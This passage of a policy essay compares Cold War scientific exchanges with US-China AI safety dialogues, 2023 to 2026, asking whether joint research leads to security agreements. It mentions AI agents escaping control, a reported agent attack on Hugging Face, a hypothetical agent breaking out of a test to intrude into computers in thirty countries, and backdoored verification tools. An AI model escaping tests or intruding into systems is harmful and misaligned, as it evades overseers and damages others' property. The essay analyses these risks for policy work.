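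Hecker ran the laboratory and championed the programme, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but his account contains a better argument against it than the Cox committee's. He believes the Chinese were less interested in particular secrets than in how American laboratories recruited, trained and organised their scientists. Officials who check documents for secrets cannot stop visitors from learning this. China later rebuilt its weapons laboratory along similar lines to the American ones, with large computers, advanced experimental facilities and its own graduate school. However, Chinese students could learn much the same things at American universities, and China did most of the rebuilding after the laboratory exchanges had ended.

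The attempt to restart the cooperation failed over the wording of a letter. In 2004 General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the American official responsible for the weapons laboratories, could get Washington to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Qian would not give way because the Cox Report had hurt him and his colleagues at home, where many people had come to believe their life's work was stolen.

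By the mid-1990s the scientists on the two sides got on well, and the head of the Chinese laboratory could approve foreign collaborations himself. Goodwill between experts was not enough, so Ding's condition of trust must mean trust between governments, or at least their willingness to take a risk. When the Americans refused, the Chinese still had Russia as a partner. The two countries' weapons laboratories had begun working together in 1992, on subjects closer to weapons than Washington would allow, and were still doing so in 2020. Los Alamos suspected as early as 1994 that Russia had helped China with PALs.

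### Gains without a treaty

None of this sharing clearly produced a security agreement. The Chinese exchanges came too late to influence China's decision on the CTBT. In March 1994 Du Xiangwan, a leader of the weapons laboratory, told Hecker he was certain China would sign once it had done a few more tests. China signed in 1996, before the joint projects started. Hecker thinks the early discussions on verifying a test ban, which the Cox Report cut short, could have laid a foundation for official arms control talks. That is possible, but Brad Roberts of the Livermore laboratory, in a review Hecker cites, found that later semi-official dialogues with China improved understanding without producing lasting changes in policy.

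In civilian nuclear work, technical help followed an agreement and made it easier to keep. After China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984, its specialists began training at American laboratories, and five had completed long visits by July 1994. They later built the accounting system for nuclear materials at China's first two nuclear power plants. When China joined the NPT in 1992, their institute became responsible for the technical side of compliance. The Russian exchanges, which followed the end of the Cold War, produced methods for verifying disarmament, but no treaty between the United States and Russia has yet required inspectors to verify the dismantling of warheads.

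The stronger case for this work is that it made people safer without any treaty, though nobody can count the thefts and accidents it may have prevented. Hecker saw security at Chinese civilian sites improve dramatically over some forty visits. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese teams strengthened protection at 11 facilities that held large amounts of radioactive material. Hecker is less consistent about the weapons sites. In one place he writes that he is not sure how much of the improvement reached them, and in another that security greatly improved at all Chinese nuclear sites. The more cautious statement is easier to believe, since the Americans lost direct contact with the weapons complex in 1999.

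The United States and China opened a training centre for nuclear security outside Beijing in 2016. American and Chinese experts met there for an unofficial dialogue on 28 and 29 July 2026. NTI (2026), one of the organisers, describes the dialogue as a way to keep the two sides talking now that strategic competition has derailed official engagement.

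## What the Cold War cases have in common and where they differ

The table below compares the eight cases. A political opening counts only if it existed on both sides when the cooperation began. The last column uses the five relations set out at the start: cooperation may have supplied technical knowledge, carried ideas to leaders, built trust, shared a common cause with the agreement, or followed from it.

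| Cooperation | Began | Related agreement | Opening when it began? | Did the science answer a question the agreement depended on? | Trace in the record of decisions | Most likely relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Geophysical Year | 1957 | Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | No, but a thaw by 1959 | Partly: how to share the continent | Clear: American minutes on Soviet bases; Article II cites the research year | None of the five: it created the problem and supplied a model |
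| Geneva experts | 1958 | PTBT, 1963 | Yes | No: the treaty left out underground tests | Clear for the 1958 testing halt, faint for the treaty | Technical knowledge, which eased the halt and narrowed the treaty |
| Pugwash on missile defence | 1964 | ABM Treaty, 1972 | Not on this subject | Yes: whether defences make war likelier | Thin, mostly recollections | Ideas carried to leaders, plus a common cause |
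| Smallpox eradication | 1958 | BWC, 1972 | Partly | No | None | No connection |
| Détente science agreements | 1972 | ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement, 1972 | Yes | No | Clear: summit papers show separate bargaining | Common cause, and a product of the summit |
| Fusion | 1956 | INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes, in 1956 and again in 1985 | No | The 1985 joint statement lists both aims | Common cause |
| Seismologists at test sites | 1986 | Threshold Treaty protocols, 1990; CTBT, 1996 | In Moscow only | Yes: how to measure and detect tests | Clear in Congress, faint in the White House | Technical knowledge, mainly through Congress |
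| Nuclear safety methods | 1962 | Accidents agreement, 1971 | Yes, after the Cuban crisis | No: each side kept its own safeguards | American account credits the SALT delegations | No connection: the missile talks produced it |

Trust is not the most likely link between cooperation and agreement in any row of the table, though advocates mention it most. Scientists on the two sides came to trust one another in most of these cases, but there is no record of a government asking for less verification in a treaty because of that trust.

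### Subject matter and goodwill

The friendliest projects had the least effect on weapons. Smallpox eradication, fusion research and Apollo-Soyuz all led to good working relationships, but there is no sign that arms negotiators used anything that came out of them. The seismologists at Geneva fell out over how to fit a line to a few data points, yet their dispute helped determine which tests the PTBT still allowed.

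In all these cases, the people involved were working on the subject of the agreement. This was true of the seismologists in Kazakhstan, the physicists at Pugwash, the geophysicists in Antarctica, the naval officers who negotiated the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, and the Norwegians whose work on acid rain led to a convention on air pollution. The cases differ in whether cooperation helped with verification. The seismologists' work did, but the Pugwash physicists had argued about whether missile defence was wise, not how to count interceptors, and each side verified the ABM Treaty with its own satellites and radars. The geophysicists did no work on inspection either, although the Antarctic Treaty had unusually strict inspection rules. Mitrany's functionalism predicts that the subject of cooperation should hardly matter, but the record on weapons contradicts this.

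Scientists whose research bore directly on an agreement could also make it harder to reach. New readings from American tests undid the experts' agreement of 1958, and officials who disliked a full test ban used them effectively against it. Vaccine research could not have damaged the BWC in this way.

In *Working with the Adversary*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, McDonnell (2023) found that rivals are more likely to start and sustain cooperation on nuclear risks when leaders do not think the deal will put either side ahead, when they are willing to give up quick benefits for distant ones, and when cheating is hard to hide. Scientists can do a great deal to make cheating harder to hide. They can sometimes help with the first condition, as the physicists did when they argued that missile defences would leave both countries worse off. They can do little about the second,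 for example when a president wants to look tough before an election.

McDonnell also advises governments to make inspections intrusive enough to catch cheating in time, but not so intrusive that they become a way of gathering intelligence. Diplomats could have agreed on that principle, but designing suitable inspections and showing that the instruments complied was technical work, some of which Soviet and American scientists did together. A Soviet participant in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment told a symposium that the two sides had developed "antiintrusive" equipment, which kept them from recording data outside the agreed limits. According to Lowenthal, the chief designer of Soviet nuclear weapons supervised the Black Sea experiment in person the next year and confirmed that the detectors could show that a warhead was present without revealing how it was built.

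### Whether cooperation needed a political opening

All the agreements in the table came when leaders on both sides wanted them, or at least had stopped objecting. When leaders on either side objected, even sensible technical proposals failed. On 21 July 1955 Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which American and Soviet aircraft would fly over each other's territory so that each government could see that the other was not preparing for war. Moscow rejected it two weeks later. McDonnell treats the proposal as a plain failure.

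An opening could also produce an agreement without joint science. The United States had been planning a nuclear-armed NATO force, and the Soviet Union feared that it would bring West Germany closer to having the bomb. Measurements could not settle how much say West Germany should have. Between 1964 and 1966 the two governments agreed on an arrangement that kept nuclear weapons out of West German control, which cleared the way for the NPT.

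Scientists could cooperate without a political opening. Smallpox teams worked through the Vietnam War, and the INTOR fusion study continued after the invasion of Afghanistan. The three cases where scientists probably made the most difference to an agreement (Antarctica, missile defence and the test sites) all began before leaders on both sides were ready. Private scientists add little once leaders want a treaty, because leaders have delegations, laboratories and intelligence agencies to work on it. Before then, a physicist with a friend in the Kremlin may be the only person working on the problem with anyone from the other side. But the agreements came only once politics had changed, eight years after contacts began on missile defence and four years after they began on the threshold treaty.

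Cases where cooperation created the opening for an agreement are much harder to find. The Geneva experts gave Eisenhower a reason to halt tests, but both governments had been willing to discuss a ban before the experts met. The IGY made a settlement with the Soviet Union necessary, but it did so by bringing Soviet bases to Antarctica. The closest case is the seismologists' private project in Kazakhstan, which helped win the 1986 House vote that pushed a reluctant president back into test-ban talks. Even so, the first result was the ratification of a treaty that restricted neither side much. If Pugwash persuaded Soviet leaders to want limits on missile defence, it did more than any of these, but the evidence is too thin to be sure.

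The eight rows are also fewer than eight independent tests, because nearly all of them concern the same two governments and some involve the same people. Artsimovich appears in the fusion and missile defence cases, Velikhov in fusion and seismology, and Mikhailov in the test-site experiments and the later exchanges on warhead safety. The apparent general effect of scientific contact in Moscow may therefore be due to three or four unusually well-placed men.

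### The selection problem

Anyone who studies only the exchanges that preceded a treaty will overestimate the effect of exchanges. Suppose two rivals start 40 joint projects, and an arms agreement follows four of them within a few years. If historians write only about those four, cooperation will seem to lead to agreements every time, when the rate is actually one in ten. Agreements might also have been just as likely without the projects.

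Much of the writing on science diplomacy looks for the causes of success mainly in cases that succeeded. The United States Institute of Peace's *Science Diplomacy for Conflict Prevention*, which describes a research programme, asks why some scientific collaborations turned into noteworthy Track II efforts and looks for their "active ingredient". Lowenthal, reporting to the same institute, names seven ingredients of success, among them sound science, enough time, a degree of self-interest and a willingness to consider new possibilities. He took them from a symposium of people who had been involved, most of whom had successes to describe. The scripted Soviet-American meetings that William Perry recalls in the same report had good scientists, a shared interest in avoiding nuclear war and plenty of time. They lacked the willingness to consider new possibilities, which Gorbachev later brought.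 That ingredient is therefore largely the same thing as the political opening.

Popular histories do include failures, but usually as a prelude to successes. OpenMind's *Science Needs Diplomacy, Diplomacy Needs Science* describes an international research council that faltered after the First World War and collapsed in 1931. Allied leaders worried that it might contradict their foreign policy, the defeated countries resented how slowly it admitted them, and many German academics turned down their invitations. The article then presents CERN and the IGY as part of a "string of successes".

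Pugwash also had failures. Evangelista and colleagues discuss the historian Gordon Barrett's research on the Chinese scientists who took part until 1964. The Communist Party chose them more for political reliability than for expertise, told them what to say and questioned them when they came home. Barrett believes the purpose was partly to hide China's bomb programme, which became impossible after the country's first nuclear test in 1964. The historian John Krige objects that Barrett has no evidence that the other participants were fooled, and that Western delegates served national strategies too. On either reading, years of contact did not lead China to agree to any arms limits. In 1969 the Czechoslovak group begged Pugwash not to discuss the Soviet invasion of their country at a meeting. Pugwash refused, and the group's participation ended bitterly.

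Academic historians have taken over the subject from Rotblat and other insiders, but they have not yet corrected the picture. Lodovica Clavarino, another contributor to the same forum, thinks the organisation's effect on governments is probably the hardest question about it, and notes that these historians have mostly not addressed that question.

Some of the bias understates the influence of scientific contacts, because officials rarely credit the outsider whose idea they took. Lowenthal also claims that private contacts sometimes calmed governments that might have reacted drastically to a rival's actions. A success of that kind would leave no treaty as evidence.

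### What the statistics can show

Counting every joint paper, not just the famous collaborations, might get around the problem. The best evidence of this kind concerns the effect of politics on science. Wagner and Cai (2022), in *Changes in co-publication patterns among China, the European Union (28)*, counted the papers that American, Chinese and European researchers wrote together between 2016 and 2021. The number of papers by Americans and Chinese together began to fall in 2019, before the pandemic and amid growing quarrels over technology and intellectual property. Papers by Americans and Europeans, or by Europeans and Chinese, showed no similar drop, which suggests that neither the pandemic nor a general decline in joint work was responsible. Because papers appear a year or more after the work behind them, collaboration between Americans and Chinese had probably started to decline even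 earlier.

This matches what happened to the détente exchanges after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But scientific contact could depend on politics and still improve political relations a little. To measure that effect, a researcher would need something that increased scientific contact for reasons unrelated to politics.

Economists have studied how trade affects conflict by using a change in trade that did not depend on relations between governments. *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade* uses data from 1962 to 2014 and the fact that air transport improved faster than shipping, which raised trade more between some pairs of countries than others because of their geography. The study found that more trade made military conflict less likely and less intense. This result may not carry over to science, because a government that breaks off trade loses income and jobs, while one that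 cancels a seminar series, as Washington did in 1980, loses very little. The study also measures conflict rather than arms agreements.

Among the Cold War cases, the IGY comes closest to this kind of natural experiment. Its dates were chosen partly to match the solar cycle, which peaked in 1957–58 regardless of East-West relations. It is also the case where science seems to have contributed most, which is perhaps encouraging for the advocates. But it is only one case, and both governments had plenty of political reasons for building their stations.

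### Ideas, leaders and money

Adler and Evangelista give experts more credit than other scholars do, but they emphasise different things. Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* is mainly about where the ideas came from. No two nuclear powers had fought a nuclear war, so leaders had no experience of how one might begin or how to avoid it. They relied on theories and models instead, and in Adler's account this reliance gave the American experts who produced them their influence.

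Evangelista focuses more on how ideas reached the leaders of a closed state. *Unarmed Forces* (1999) follows nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces from Khrushchev to Yeltsin. He concludes that transnational groups "at times played a crucial role" in Soviet policy by supplying information and ideas that the society lacked, which strengthened moderate responses against hard-line ones. Reviewing the book in *The End of the Cold War*, Abrams (2001) found the case strong and welcomed it as an answer to the belief that Reagan's military spending had forced the Soviet Union to give in.

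Evangelista had anticipated the selection problem. In a note to *The paradox of state strength*, he wrote that the book would compare issues where transnational groups were active with issues where they were not, periods with and without a window of opportunity, and moderate outcomes with hard-line ones. This is a better design than most work on the subject has, but it could not supply the documents needed. Another note cites Central Committee papers from early 1960, when Rotblat had suggested a Pugwash meeting to help with technical disagreements in the test-ban talks, but these papers concern whether Soviet scientists should attend. The party's archive is good evidence of its control over the scientists, but much weaker evidence of their influence on the party.

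The later history of arms control is hard to reconcile with Adler's argument. Cameron, a historian of the SALT talks, notes that Thomas Schelling, one of the American theorists, complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks" since the early 1970s. Schelling thought it was meant to keep the balance between the superpowers stable, and the 1972 agreements had suited that purpose well. If both governments had absorbed the theory, they would hardly have abandoned it so soon. More likely they followed it where it suited them, which would also explain why they limited interceptors in 1972 but not missiles with several warheads.

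Other writers credit leaders. An encyclopedia essay published by American Foreign Relations attributes the INF Treaty and START largely to Gorbachev's initiative. It also describes how quarrels between American departments delayed agreements. One member of the National Security Council staff said that Washington might fail to get a START treaty even if the Soviets did not exist. Contact with foreign scientists could do little to reduce these quarrels, except indirectly, by changing votes in Congress.

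Those who stress the balance of power argue that treaties follow from relations between states. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from a Washington defence think tank, argues that agreements to cap and cut weapons became relatively easy once the two countries no longer feared each other's every move. Its best example is the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which committed the United States and Russia to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads each, in the same year that the United States left the ABM Treaty. By the physicists' reasoning, abandoning limits on defence should have made such cuts harder. But this view explains the 1972 agreements much less well, because the two countries were still rivals then.

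The most serious challenge to Evangelista is economic. In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that scholars of ideas had tested their theories against a weak version of the economic explanation. They argue that the Soviet Union was declining faster than those scholars assumed, and that changes in global production made its isolation from the West more costly. The more clearly these pressures favored one policy, the less it mattered who suggested it. Brooks and Wohlforth therefore examine Soviet hard-liners, who felt the same pressures but resisted the new ideas. If even the hard-liners came to accept a retreat, the pressures were probably enough to cause it without those ideas. In *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, English (2002) replied that this neglects the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev, and Brooks and Wohlforth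 answered that he had misunderstood their research design.

Their argument is about the 1980s, so it does not challenge Evangelista's account of the ABM Treaty. It also explains why Moscow wanted to cut spending better than it explains what Moscow chose to give up. Hard-liners in the Politburo opposed admitting American seismologists, whatever their views on the budget. The Soviet biological weapons programme is hard for both sides to explain, because scientists were among its promoters and it continued through the economic decline that, on their argument, should have ended it.

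## American and Chinese contacts on AI safety, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese contacts on AI safety would make a ninth row in that comparison, though some of its cells would be blank for now. AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their makers did not intend. Scientists from the two countries have been meeting about it since 2023. In September 2026 their governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

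| Date | Scientists | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | First International Dialogue on AI Safety, in England | Washington tightens controls on chip exports |
| November 2023 | | Both sign the Bletchley Declaration; Biden and Xi agree to hold AI talks |
| March 2024 | Second dialogue, in Beijing | |
| May 2024 | | Talks in Geneva |
| September 2024 | Third dialogue, in Venice | |
| November 2024 | | Biden and Xi back human control over the use of nuclear weapons |
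| July 2025 | Fourth dialogue, in Shanghai | |
| May 2026 | | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to new talks |
| September 2026 | | First session under Trump; agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | | Washington tightens chip controls; Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

### Bletchley and the private dialogues

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that warned the most capable AI models could do serious and even catastrophic harm and promised joint efforts to understand the risks. The declaration did not limit any weapon or military activity, so it was not a security agreement.

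The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Gardels compares with Pugwash, had begun a few weeks earlier at an English country house. The Chinese participants were well connected, and included Andrew Yao, China's most honoured computer scientist, and later Xue Lan, who chaired an expert committee that advised the Chinese government on AI. The best-known Western participants, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, worked in Canada, and most of the Americans were university researchers without obvious access to the White House. Pugwash had been better connected in Washington, and some of its American members went on to work for presidents.

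In Beijing in March 2024, the group proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, a system should not copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. At the Venice meeting, the group asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies and fund research on verification. These are recommendations to governments and laboratories, much like the early Pugwash papers on missile defence.

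The official talks had a separate origin. Biden and Xi agreed to them in California two weeks after Bletchley, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not meet again in that format. That November, in Peru, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

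More than two years passed between Geneva and the next official session on AI. The scientists met in Venice and Shanghai during that time, but their meetings did not bring the officials back. Relations between the governments had to improve first. The governments fought a trade war in 2025 and reached a truce that autumn.

President Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 was the first by an American president in nearly nine years. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), he and Xi discussed regulating AI there and agreed to start government talks. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credits the visit with bringing AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue between the two governments. Stanford's DigiChina project consulted American specialists and others for *What Trump and Xi achieved in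 Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, and they were less sure what the new channels would achieve.

### The September agreement

*U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported days before the first session that Washington was willing to discuss risks the two countries shared. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng on 20 September. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). The officials in charge of tariffs were therefore also in charge of AI safety. They had direct access to both leaders, which the Geneva officials had lacked, but their role also tied the AI talks to the trade truce. The truce was due to expire on 10 November, and the leaders extended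 it by only two months.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the AI paragraphs of both accounts, which match closely. Both announce a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

The American and Chinese statements differ in small ways. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing promised it "in November 2026". The two governments evidently had not settled on one English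 text, as they would have for a treaty. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, and that the Chinese statement gave little detail.

The incident channel resembles the 1971 accidents agreement, but that agreement listed the situations that called for a warning. Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which AI incidents would justify using the new channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

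In a television interview after the September session, Bessent described some of the risks he had in mind. 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, a Hong Kong report of the interview, lists AI agents that escape control and non-state groups, including those operating in cyberspace. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as writing and running programs. Bessent also discussed a recent attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI tools. He blamed OpenAI's management and said the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

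A similar incident would test the channel. Suppose an AI agent breaks out of a test at an American company and spends the weekend breaking into computers in thirty countries, including a few in China. The company notices on Monday, but it may want to know how bad the damage is and who might sue before it tells the American government, which cannot warn Beijing until then. Meanwhile, a Chinese security agency has traced the intrusion to an American address and has to decide whether it was an accident or an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union owned the weapons they promised to report on in 1971. Washington does not own the AI models, so its ability to keep a promise to warn Beijing depends on rules that make companies report to it.

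Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the two governments need practice in talking before an emergency. This is sensible, since an official who has never spoken to his counterpart will probably hesitate to call during one.

### November in Shenzhen

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and to set up a direct channel so that either could quickly report a serious incident involving its models. "We should harbor no illusions about the differences" between the two countries, he added, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He gave no starting date for the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert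 Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

It is unclear whether the November session took place. Bessent had said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks and how to communicate in an emergency, and in his New York speech he said that the leaders' meeting there would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's remark that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but mentions neither a session of the dialogue nor the incident channel. Officials may have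 talked on the sidelines and counted that as the session. Neither side has announced any exchange of testing methods.

Bessent reported the clearest result on AI the next day, when he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act on its own in major military actions. Later in the interview he said more narrowly that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

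Under the first wording, a person would have to approve each shot by an air-defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles. Under the second, a general could order an offensive and leave every later choice of target to software. Xinhua's version, in which AI "always remains under human control", is a statement by Xi, not an agreement, and does not mention the military. The 2024 understanding in Peru covered much less, but both governments announced it in nearly the same words. By the definition used for the Cold War cases, the Shenzhen understanding is not a security agreement until both governments put their names to a text. It also contains no means of verification, and one is hard to imagine, since an inspector looking at a drone cannot tell whether its operator made any decisions.

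### Chips

On Monday 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also covered chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced China could buy with a licence. It also reports that, according to Bessent, the Chinese had ordered few because they wanted to build their own. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the leaders holding hands and hugging briefly, with the disputes over chips and export controls unresolved.

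Washington had also tightened the chip controls in October 2023, a month before Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks, and in December 2024, about two weeks after they met in Peru. The controls changed at other times too, sometimes becoming looser, so the dates may be partly coincidence. Still, they show that American officials under both presidents saw no need to relax the competition in order to discuss the risks. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted the United States to stay ahead.

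The Cold War offers support for keeping safety cooperation separate from technological competition. The superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 while racing to put more warheads on their missiles. But export controls can directly hinder cooperation. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington refused to export the equipment for a seismic station that Moscow had already accepted at Obninsk. Safety researchers trying to run a joint experiment on rented chips in Singapore or Malaysia might now face a similar obstacle, depending on how officials apply the new rules.

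### What counts as joint research

American and Chinese experts talk about AI safety research much more than they do it together. Some of their best-known joint documents are statements of opinion. A paper on managing extreme AI risks, published in *Science* in May 2024, recommended policies and reported no experiments. Its authors included Bengio, Hinton, Yao and Xue, as well as several researchers at American universities. In Singapore in 2025, researchers from both countries helped write a list of priorities for future AI safety research.

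Some joint papers have technical content. A group at Peking University led a long survey of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, with co-authors at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere. The survey summarizes other people's results. Chinese and American academics also write many AI papers together, some of which bear on safety. They arrange these papers themselves, through former students and old colleagues, rather than through any programme between the two countries. They do so despite the decline in joint papers that Wagner and Cai found across all fields.

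Joint testing of AI models would be the closest equivalent to the seismologists' work in Kazakhstan, but official joint testing has mostly left China out. In November 2024 the United States and several of its partners started a network of government AI safety institutes, which tested models in joint exercises. China was not a founding member, and in February 2025 it set up its own counterpart, an association of Chinese research bodies. The American institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that year and published an unfavorable report. It could do this without DeepSeek's help because the company had released the models for anyone to download.

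Openly released models partly substitute for cooperation. A laboratory in California can examine the internals of such a Chinese model without asking permission, much as satellites let each superpower count the other's launchers. Chinese researchers cannot do the same with the leading American models, which their makers keep on their own servers, and neither side can examine a model that the other has not released. For those models, the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects would be the closest the two governments come to joint work. They would tell each other how they test, but nobody has proposed in public that American and Chinese officials test the same model and compare results, as British and Soviet physicists did with the plasma in the T-3 machine.

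### Whether the scientists prompted the governments

The private dialogues came before the governments' agreements, though only just before the first. The scientists first met in October 2023, but Britain had already invited China to the Bletchley summit, so their meeting cannot explain why China came. They had met four times before Trump and Xi agreed to new talks in May 2026, which left plenty of time for their ideas to reach officials.

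It is harder to trace those ideas in what the governments did. Xi's insistence on human control resembles the scientists' red lines, but Chinese official guidelines on AI ethics had already stated in 2021 that AI should always remain under human control. The scientists may have strengthened that view or made it more specific, but they did not introduce it.

The officials' explanations leave out the scientists. In New York, Bessent said the dialogue had begun at Trump's direction, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), whose summary of the speech mentions no unofficial meetings. The Chinese commerce ministry credited the consensus between the two heads of state. This is unsurprising, since officials seldom credit outsiders and Chinese officials almost always credit the leader. Documents that might show more, such as briefing papers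 for He Lifeng, will stay closed for years, just as Millionshchikov's memorandum on Pugwash became known only long after he wrote it.

Both governments had enough other reasons to talk. Their models were becoming more powerful, AI agents had attacked a well-known company, and prominent people in technology and politics had spent weeks calling for stricter rules. Relations had also been fairly stable since the autumn of 2025, as Bessent said. In July, former American officials gave another reason that had little to do with trust. They thought safety talks would show Washington how far China's AI had advanced and where China was vulnerable, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Chinese officials can read that too, and may decide to say less. Khrushchev refused to let inspectors in to investigate earthquakes partly because he thought they would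 also spy.

On present evidence, the thaw and the fear of powerful AI most likely led to both the private dialogues and the September agreement. Without the dialogues, officials would probably still have reached an agreement with much the same three sentences about AI. The case for the scientists' influence would be stronger if officials had taken a definition of a reportable incident, or a method of testing, from their meetings. The incident channel still has no such definition and no start date. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

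## What the record predicts for joint AI safety research

In the Cold War cases, scientists influenced a security agreement mainly when they worked on its subject, and governments signed only when their leaders were ready. If joint AI safety research follows the same pattern, research on how to check compliance with a limit on AI could help shape that limit, but friendly relations between AI researchers will have little effect on whether countries agree to one. The two countries' choice of subject therefore matters a great deal, and the subject has to be one they can safely share.

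### What rivals can afford to share

In 2025, 22 researchers at universities and institutes in Europe and North America compared four areas of AI safety research by four risks of cooperation (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, including in ways nobody wants. It could help the weaker side catch up. It could expose secrets unrelated to AI, for example if a team studying AI-driven cyberattacks needs to know how a country's networks are defended. And it could give a partner a chance to do harm, such as planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

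| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

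Verification suits joint research because it confirms a claim that somebody has already made, such as how much computing power went into training a model. Confirming the figure does not improve the model, and the parties can agree beforehand to check only what both already know about. The main dangers are that inspectors in a data centre might learn about more than they came to check, such as its security systems, and that a partner might build a backdoor into the verification tools that lets it fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

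Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents or for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They are the best suited to joint research because writing them mostly means recording common knowledge. The risk is that governments and companies will shape them to favour themselves, as they have with international standards.

Infrastructure means shared computers and software, which a partner could use for other purposes. Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, pose a less obvious problem: testers have to draw out a model's best performance to find out how much harm it could do, and their methods can also be used to improve the model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products.

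The ranking reflects the researchers' judgements of which subjects are least dangerous to share. They did not set out to weigh the benefits of each area, so the ranking is little help in deciding which would be worth sharing.

RAND is more cautious. It wants American officials to get to know Chinese experts now, in case they need them later, but thinks it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and keep to subjects like risk management and incident reporting. Its reason is that many safety methods also make AI more useful, which is the biggest difference between AI safety and the locks on nuclear weapons. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can teach it Communist Party ideology as easily as respect for freedom. A test of hacking ability can also be used as training material. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which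 would help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips. An army might also be tempted to use a better-behaved model where it is still too unreliable.

RAND answers the objection that China's researchers will find most of this out for themselves by saying that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. That is a fair argument against joint work on making models safer. But none of RAND's examples concerns verification, so they give little reason to avoid the one technical area that Bucknall and colleagues favour. RAND's historical argument is weaker. It says that earlier contact between experts helped the United States share the idea of its locks with the Soviet Union, but McNaughton shared it in a speech, and good relations between the American and Chinese weapons laboratories in the 1990s did not last after the Cox Report.

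### What the Cold War cases add

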